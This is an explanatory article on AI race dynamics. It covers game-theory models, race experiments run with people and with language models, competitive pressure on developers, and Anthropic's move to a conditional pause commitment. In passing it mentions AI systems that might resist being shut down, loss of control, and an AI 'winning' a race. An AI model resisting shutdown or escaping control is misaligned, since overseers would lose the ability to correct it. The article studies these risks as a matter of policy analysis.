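# Race dynamics between AI developers and the argument that others will continue anyway

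## What the AI race is and what the argument against restraint says

Race dynamics in AI development occur when each developer's fear of falling behind makes it move faster or accept more risk than it would if its rivals also held back. Company executives and government officials often respond to calls to slow down by arguing that slowing would be pointless or harmful because less careful rivals would carry on. This is the "others will continue" argument. Some of the people who make it build AI and consider it dangerous, and at least one large company, Anthropic, has rewritten its safety policy based on it.

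### Who is competing, and for what

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. In late 2026 the leading ones are the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, have signed an AI accord with the Trump administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their main foreign rivals are Chinese. Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish models that anyone can download, and the newest are nearly as capable as the best American models, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

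The companies compete for customers, investors and scarce researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI has postponed its sale while it works on safety, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The sums involved also give many people outside the companies a stake in speed. Roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

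The American and Chinese governments compete for military and national advantage. President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and suggested that winning would itself help with the technology's risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In China, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times that American companies want everyone else to slow down because their own lead is getting harder to keep.

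Rivalry of this kind exists in most industries, and most of it is not a race in the strict sense. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) distinguish races by their clearly defined goal state, so countries trying to outgrow one another are not in a "GDP race". A carmaker that brings out a new model a year late loses sales but may win them back, whereas latecomers in a race to be first cannot recover what they lost. AI competition could become such a race if the prize is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else. Advocates of racing expect this advantage to come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent people at every kind of thinking, or from superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

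Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that sole control of it confers a decisive advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets it, and that some other actor is racing or likely to start. The case depends most on the second assumption. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that it requires a sudden jump in military capability, since rivals could keep pace if gains were gradual, and that the new system would also have to defeat an opponent's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Those who expect a sudden jump usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A developer who automates its research first might then pull away from the rest.

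People disagree about whether AI competition has such a finish. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. By July 2026, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, had described the world as locked in a deadly race towards an "intelligence explosion", in a comment that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Race dynamics can arise either way, because a company that expects to lose customers and funding if a rival ships a month earlier has a reason to cut its tests short, even if the competition continues afterwards. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the pressure to deploy before adequate safety testing as an amplifier of other dangers that makes both deliberate misuse and loss of control more likely.

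### What holding back would mean

Restraint means choosing not to build, train, release or sell something, or delaying it, because of the harm it may cause. Unilateral restraint means holding back regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic used to promise a version of this, saying it would stop training any model that reached a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors racing ahead, according to Semafor.

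Coordinated restraint means holding back on condition that rivals do the same. Anthropic moved to this position in June 2026, writing in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies took a similar line and asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools this would require. Their statement, which thezvi reprinted in full, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, criticised this sort of conditional offer in September. He wrote that companies frightened by their own unreleased models should slow down and stop pretending that they need anyone's permission, as The Straits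 Times reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Proposals also differ in how much they would hold back. Pausing means stopping some activity for a time, such as training models beyond a given capability. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that set off the calls of September 2026 to slow down. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said much the same, that progress would stay rapid but safety checks would make it slower than it could be.

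The line between pacing and pausing is not sharp, and Amodei has placed "full pacing" and "pause" close together on a scale of possible agreements. But the difference matters to the case against restraint. A developer that stops for six months lets its rivals gain six months on it, while one that slows a little loses only the difference in speed. Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage. An argument that succeeds against a long pause may therefore fail against modest pacing.

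### Three versions of the argument

People who say that others will continue may mean quite different things by it, and the claims need different evidence.

The no-difference version of the argument holds that restraint changes nothing, because someone else will do the same thing anyway. Amodei stated it clearly in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*: "If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast." The reason given is that the recipe is simple, since powerful systems emerge from the right combination of data and raw computation, and no single company controls either. Palantir, an American maker of military and intelligence software, applied the same reasoning to weapons in April 2026. Its manifesto, as summarised by DW, treated the arrival of AI weapons as settled and left open only who would build them and for what purpose. This version depends entirely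 on the replacement probability, the chance that someone else does the thing if you do not, and on how long the replacement takes. Amodei's phrase "nearly as fast" allows for some delay.

In the worse-hands version of the argument, holding back makes things worse because less careful or hostile actors take the lead. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, granted in September 2026 that autonomous agents could compromise cybersecurity, but saw a much greater danger if "a malevolent actor has access to an AI that's better" than America's own, according to Anews' *White House economic adviser downplays market risks from AI safety warnings* (2026). Anthropic has made the point about careless competitors as well as malevolent ones, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. Each side in a rivalry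 tends to believe it would handle AI better than the other, but anyone who makes this argument has to show that they would, and by enough to outweigh the danger that their own haste adds.

In the lost-influence version of the argument, an actor who holds back loses the power to improve how others behave. Anthropic gave this as a reason for revising its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The revised policy warns that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, "responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research". Researchers may need the most capable systems to study how such systems go wrong, and AI may itself become useful for doing safety research. Amodei has also long hoped that a company which builds carefully and still succeeds commercially will push its competitors to match it, in what the September essay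 calls a "race to the top". The weak point is that a company at the frontier also adds to the pressure on everyone else, so the argument holds only if its good influence outweighs that pressure.

The first two versions conflict when applied to the same decision. If the outcome will be the same whoever builds a system, it cannot also matter greatly that the right people build it first. But they can both hold at different levels, which is how Amodei's January essay combines them. In that essay, if one company in a democratic country dropped out, another would soon replace it, but if all those companies slowed together, authoritarian countries would keep going and might come out ahead.

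That second step goes further than an argument against unilateral restraint. All three versions concern an actor who holds back while others do not. Rejecting coordinated restraint as well requires the further claim that rivals cannot be brought to an agreement or cannot be held to it. Amodei made this claim in January, citing the value of the technology and the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism. By September he was proposing that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking into account how hard it is to check compliance.

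### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of the problem. In both, two developers each decide whether to hold back or race, and higher numbers represent results a developer prefers. Only the order of the numbers matters for the basic logic.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to represent the view of those who favour racing, with these payoffs:

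| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A therefore does better to race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

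In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Lowering the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 is enough to produce one:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A now prefers to do whatever B does, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 3*p* to A on average, while racing is worth 2 whatever B does, so A holds back when *p* is above two-thirds. The exact threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. In the prisoner's dilemma there is no threshold, because holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*, which is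 larger for every possible value of *p*.

How developers can escape the race depends on which game describes AI. In an assurance game, they can do it mainly through verification, by giving each other good evidence of what they are doing. In a prisoner's dilemma such evidence is not enough, because a developer who knows that its rival has stopped still does better by continuing. Something must also change the payoffs, such as a law, a penalty, or the prospect of retaliation in later dealings. Retaliation is a weaker deterrent if the winner of the race would be too powerful to retaliate against.

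Axios called the position of the American companies a classic prisoner's dilemma, an assumption common in public debate. Katzke and Futerman argue that this model doesn't fit states. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would overpower the armed forces of a great power. A state that lost control of such a system would then face the same threat to its survival as a state that lost the race, and a state that came close to winning would give its rivals a reason to attack first. Winning alone would therefore be worse than mutual restraint, which makes the race an assurance game, or what they call a "trust dilemma", rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

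That conclusion holds only if governments see the danger. A government that dismisses it will still give racing alone a payoff of 4, and Trump called the companies' warnings a hoax in September 2026. Two rivals can therefore assign different payoffs to the same outcomes. Companies' payoffs may also differ from those of states, because investors reward a lead long before anyone knows whether the technology is under control.

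Mutual racing may not be a bad result for the racers. If both would do better by racing than by holding back together, the game is a "deadlock", and they have nothing to coordinate about. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whether mutual racing is better depends on the risk of disaster. In any single round, two players earn 2 points each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole game, two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each, while two who always develop unsafely can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster that wipes out their winnings. Once the probability of disaster exceeds about 13%, the players would do better if both developed safely, even though unsafe development remains the tempting choice in every round.

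The dispute over restraint thus comes down to three questions. What drives developers to take risks they would prefer to avoid? For which actors and decisions, if any, is the "others will continue" argument sound? Under what conditions can rivals hold back together?

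## How a race rewards taking risks: the formal models and experiments

Caution takes time and effort that a less cautious rival can use to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) captured this in a small mathematical model, in *Racing to the Precipice*, that researchers still build on. It shows how a team that badly wants to avoid a disaster can still run a high risk of causing one.

### One winner, and safety that costs speed

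In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome, so the precautions of a team that comes second do not reduce the risk.

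A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by a gap *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can draw level only by choosing *s* − *D*, and must go slightly lower to overtake. Overtaking gives the follower a working AI with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so that is what it is worth. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. The follower does better to overtake when

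*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it takes more care than that, the follower has a reason to undercut it. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula. With a gap of 0.2, it gives these results:

| Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level (*D*/*e*) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
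| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |

In the middle row, if the leader raised its safety level from 0.4 to 0.5, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of about 0.3. The follower's expected payoff would then be 0.3, compared with 0.25 for staying behind. So the leader stays at 0.4, where it can expect a payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. Both would do much better, with payoffs of 1 and 0.5, if the leader took every precaution and the follower let it win. But the leader cannot take every precaution unless it can trust the follower to hold back.

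The leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to the enmity, so halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A lead makes the leader safer only if the leader uses it to take precautions, which it always does in this model because winning by a wider margin brings no extra benefit.

### More rivals and more information

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues give each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and the one that skimps most on safety wins. As µ approaches zero, the only equilibrium (a set of choices that no team would gain by changing alone) is for every team to take no precautions. When µ is large, capability usually decides the race, so cutting corners gains a team little.

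The number of teams matters because it affects how close the runner-up is. The average gap between the best two of *n* teams is µ/(*n* + 1), so a race between five teams leaves the leader half the average cushion of a race between two. What the teams know also matters. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the paper's formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
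|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams almost always raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because no team has a special reason to gamble if it can't tell that it is weak or that a rival is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that this described AI research fairly well, since people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Developers who can test one another's released models are closer to the case in the bottom row of the table.

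This is a weak argument for secrecy, though, because the model doesn't include agreements. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities.

### Choosing a pace

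In Armstrong's model, teams choose a safety level once, but real developers decide over months or years how fast to go. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models three companies that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The danger grows as systems become more capable and shrinks as safety researchers learn more. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain, while the commercial prize tends to go to whichever company is first.

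Each company then has two reasons to go faster than the three would choose together. It is competing for the prize, and it counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, which Gan calls the hazard externality. In the model, racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they all followed a common rule, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

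These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on research. The 69 months is the model's result and depends on these inputs. The contest's share of the gap in catastrophe risk is also uncertain. Removing the contest before the hazard externality closes over 90% of the gap. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. Its share is large in every case, so a company that feared catastrophe only for its own sake would still have a strong reason to hurry.

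*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by Tan, models two rivals who each decide when to launch, and finds that a danger to both can fail to deter either. As *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains, a misaligned system would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so the expected loss cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. For some values of the prize, each player's best choice is therefore to race, even though racing has a negative expected value once the risk is included. Tan calls this range the "Suicide Region". The result assumes only two players, who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. It also depends on each player taking for granted that someone will launch, because the loss does not cancel out when the alternative is that nobody launches.

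### How people played the race

All these models assume that players calculate their best move. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people do in practice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

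The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. But a winner who had played Unsafe risked a "setback" that wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of a setback. A player who lost the race kept their earnings, however often they had played Unsafe.

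Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely with a cap of 90% than with one of 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how they played. Neither prediction held up. People played Unsafe in 56% of rounds under both caps, counting from the second round, and the difference between the groups was negligible (a standardised effect of −0.03, where 0.2 is conventionally small). The researchers added a 10% cap in a later wave of data collection, and those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of about 0.3. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Regressions that controlled for nationality found no significant effect of the cap.

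The rival's behavior mattered more. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players may have been retaliating or trying not to lose ground.

Falling behind had a less consistent effect than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an Unsafe move. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant without controlling for the player's opening move. Among players who had just played Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were slightly more likely to do it again. Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations do not show cause and effect.

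The experiment also had no group without a rival, so it cannot show how much of the participants' risk-taking the race caused. Their choices over a few pounds are weak evidence of how an executive would treat a risk to a company or the public.

### The same race with language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, ran the same game with language models as the players in *Humans Are More Diverse*. They compared seven models with the people in the original experiment over the first five rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time, people 56%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe 22% and 33% of the time.

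People varied far more than any one model did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns, and people used all of them. The two Claude models fell almost entirely into two patterns, both of which began with both players choosing Safe. The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do.

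Pham and colleagues also tried races of three, four and five players with two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 16%, 27% and 22% of rounds respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither shows the steady rise that Armstrong's model would suggest, but the test was rough because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

There are good reasons not to treat these language models as stand-ins for developers. The researchers first tested whether an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. Instructions could also outweigh the incentives. Describing the player as risk-seeking instead of risk-averse raised Unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast,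 people's attitudes to risk, measured before the game, had almost no connection with how they played. Repeating the experiment with language models mainly adds a warning about simulations, since a model can match the human average while playing quite differently.

### Whether the winner takes everything

The formal models rely heavily on the assumption that only one player can win the prize. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that few technologies have worked this way. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but America gained no lasting dominance from it, and every developed country now has electric power. The pioneers of cars and computers also made fortunes, but other firms and countries caught up. If AI resembles these technologies, a country two years behind will have somewhat worse AI, as countries without stealth bombers had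 somewhat worse planes.

Alexander accepts two exceptions. One is the atomic bomb, which a country either had or did not have. The other is a "fast takeoff", in which AI recursively improves itself so suddenly that a six-month lead becomes overwhelming. But a developer in a fast takeoff would have no time to correct a system's faults before it became vastly more powerful, so anyone who expects one has the strongest reason to worry about safety. Alexander complains that many people call AI an ordinary technology when discussing safety and a decisive race when discussing delay.

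Those who think AI is a decisive race reply that the historical examples miss what is new about AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind". The writer Hunter Ash adds that deterrence is possible with nuclear weapons because a country can build them without firing them. Ash argues that building AGI would be the same act as using it, so a country that held back would have no way to retaliate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes both and answers that even a country that fears losing does best to hold back if its rival does, provided the chance of disaster is high enough.

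The examples of electricity and cars cannot show which of these views is right, because neither technology could speed up its own development. Even if Aschenbrenner is right, the leading country has to use its lead. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* considers what a country would do with AGI built a year or two before China's. It would gain very little if it simply let China catch up. The race is worth winning in the strong sense only if the winner is willing to use its lead to stop others from catching up, and people who urge their country to race seldom explain how it would do so.

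The evidence is mixed on whether a single company will win the AI market. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI models have become commodities, because several perform about equally well and spending more on training has not given any company a lasting advantage. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) expects a few companies to take most of the profits, because training costs keep newcomers out and talent and good data are scarce. Both could be right if the market settles into a handful of companies of similar strength, though each could still fear dropping out of the group. *Beyond Monoliths* also refers to a "perceived" winner-take-all market, and the perception may be enough to make companies hurry.

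In Gan's model, if every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added, so the companies would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Gan notes that real publication falls well short of this, because companies release their findings late, keep some of them private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading them. A leader whose rivals catch up after a few months can still make money in those months, so easy copying weakens the race but does not end it.

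### What caution costs and what it earns

In Armstrong's model, each increase in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. Real precautions can slow a developer much less. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander has estimated that safety regulations would add at most 1–2% to training costs. If that estimate is right, a developer would gain almost nothing by skipping the required precautions, and fear of rivals is a poor excuse for opposing the rules.

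Some precautions take time, such as learning how to control one generation of systems before building the next. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would leave less time, money and people for this work. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, up from 5%, would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Slowing down together would lower it far more.

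Slowing down helps in Gan's model because it gives safety researchers more time to learn. If they learned nothing useful, a slower pace could raise the total risk, since the world would spend more time exposed to dangerous systems that nobody had made safer. Anyone who argues for delay therefore has to explain how people would use the extra time.

The models also leave out customers, who may prefer a product that works reliably. A company whose assistant deletes users' files will lose business, so it has a commercial reason to fix that fault even in a race. But buyers can reward only the safety they can see, and they cannot easily tell whether a system would help someone build a weapon or would resist being shut down. *Beyond Monoliths* argues that companies have an incentive to play down such risks to release their models sooner. The human experiment also suggests that a private penalty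 may deter recklessness less than one would hope. The setback fell on the reckless company itself, yet people chose Unsafe just as often when the cap was 90% as when it was 60%.

### Whether moving first pays

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions whether racing benefits the racers. Grace first describes an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs each side 1 and a side that builds more than the other takes 10 from it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both sides lose everything. Building alone now costs 1 on average, while neither side loses anything if neither builds. But if the other side is going to build anyway, building costs 6 on average and abstaining costs 10. The race is then an assurance game.

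Some of Grace's friends replied with the worse-hands argument, which they thought could justify racing even if the chance of surviving were small. Grace answered with another model, in which one developer's safety work also helps its rival. The rival puts all its effort into speed, and a developer that focuses entirely on safety gives up a 50% chance of finishing first. With Grace's numbers, focusing entirely on safety is still the best choice, because it brings the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

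That conclusion depends on the rival using the safety work, and Grace's friends doubted the rival would. Grace assumed half of the work's value would carry over, but also said the models probably weren't very good and that modest changes to the numbers could reverse the advice. The example shows that even a developer who thinks it would handle AI better than its rivals may do more good by making them safer than by beating them.

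In a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace wrote that one side could at least win an ordinary arms race, whereas the winner of this one might be the AI. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace responds to the objection that companies and governments are in fact racing. Grace imagines cities competing to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether treasure or enemy soldiers are inside. The cities' haste would show what they believed about the horses, but not that another city should join in.

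Enmity in Armstrong's model also raises the question of how much a developer should mind losing. Alexander is less worried about losing than most. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that a superintelligence under human control would create such abundance that its owner, whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg, would have little reason to oppress anyone. Ash thinks the losing side would be ruined. Alexander may well be too trusting, since people with power do not always stop at what they need. But the model is a reason to be careful about accepting Ash's view too readily, because the more firmly each side believes that losing would be unbearable, the less safety each side chooses.

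## How competitive pressure changes what AI companies do

The formal models reduce competition to a single prize for whoever finishes first. Real companies face competitive pressure much sooner, because customers, investors and staff can leave at any time. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, which required it to describe its finances and the risks to its business. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from one company, which presents itself as unusually careful.

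### Revenue and investors

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. If a company in that position released nothing for half a year, the revenue it lost would depend on what its rivals released, since many customers would keep using the older model if nothing better appeared.

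Anthropic has faced this kind of competitive pressure. Its revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to an impressive OpenAI model, Astra, and to several Claude versions that users disliked, though others attribute it to the season. OpenAI also cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September. Customers can easily switch to a competitor. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year, and that many customers have no long-term contract.

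Investors also put pressure on AI companies because they are paying for future growth. In CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said Anthropic wanted investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI", even though the company admits that its safety work might not keep up with what its models can do. In the filing, Anthropic warns that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors without similar constraints. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will not pace its development alone, and that it will lose business to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

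These statements are weaker evidence than they look. Companies selling shares list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In February, eight months before it filed, Anthropic had also already made its promise to pause conditional on what its rivals do. The filing therefore did not create that position, though the share sale gives the company another reason to keep it.

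Anthropic's structure also protects it from shareholder pressure. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the board. As a public benefit corporation, the company must weigh its mission and the people it affects alongside profit. Shareholders will not be able to force the founders to hurry, but they can decline to buy more shares, which matters because the company expects to need much more money.

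### Computing power

Anthropic has to book computing power years before it knows how much its customers will use. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a New York Times count that its contracts could total up to $807 billion, including a $110 billion deal with Amazon that runs until 2036. Anthropic can cancel some of them, such as a lease from SpaceX, which it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Yeni Şafak puts the firm commitments at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate.

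Fixed costs like these make a fall in sales much more dangerous, because a company owes the same rent however many customers it has. So far, the surest way to keep customers coming has been to release a better model. The costs do not directly favour training bigger models, since the same chips can serve customers with an existing model or run safety experiments.

Anthropic is not yet under desperate financial pressure and could survive a delay of several months for now. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its revenue, down from 201% a year earlier, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). At the end of June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover more than seven years of computing at that rate, though its bills will grow as its contracts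 take effect. According to the filing, Anthropic has already delayed training one powerful model over security concerns.

### Staff and release dates

A developer that falls behind may struggle to keep its researchers. Good evidence of how competitive pressure affects safety decisions is hard to find, because companies seldom attribute those decisions to it. The State of AI reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its reputation on safety and later resigned, told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. This account is suggestive, but it is one former employee's judgement and doesn't identify a particular decision that went wrong.

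The effect of competition is clearer in release dates. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities, compared with months previously. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested an earlier model, GPT-4, said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Faster testing is not necessarily worse, but automation does not help much with abilities that testers take weeks to think of checking for.

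A rival's release can also change what a company works on. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and postponed projects such as advertising to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, less than two weeks later. The projects known to have been delayed were commercial, which shows that a company in a hurry can cut other work before it cuts safety. Whether it protects safety work in this way depends largely on what it has promised and whether anyone can hold it to the promise.

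### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

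Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed an exception to its promise in an emergency where a reckless actor, such as a rogue state, was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, added a broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

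Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026, and moved this thinking from a footnote to the centre of the policy. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are in the second group, and the policy states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

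Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement besides the fear that pausing alone would let careless developers take the lead. One was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies to act.

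Another reason was that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that governments would be ready to impose safeguards on everyone by the time models became very dangerous. The last reason was that one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

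### What replaced it

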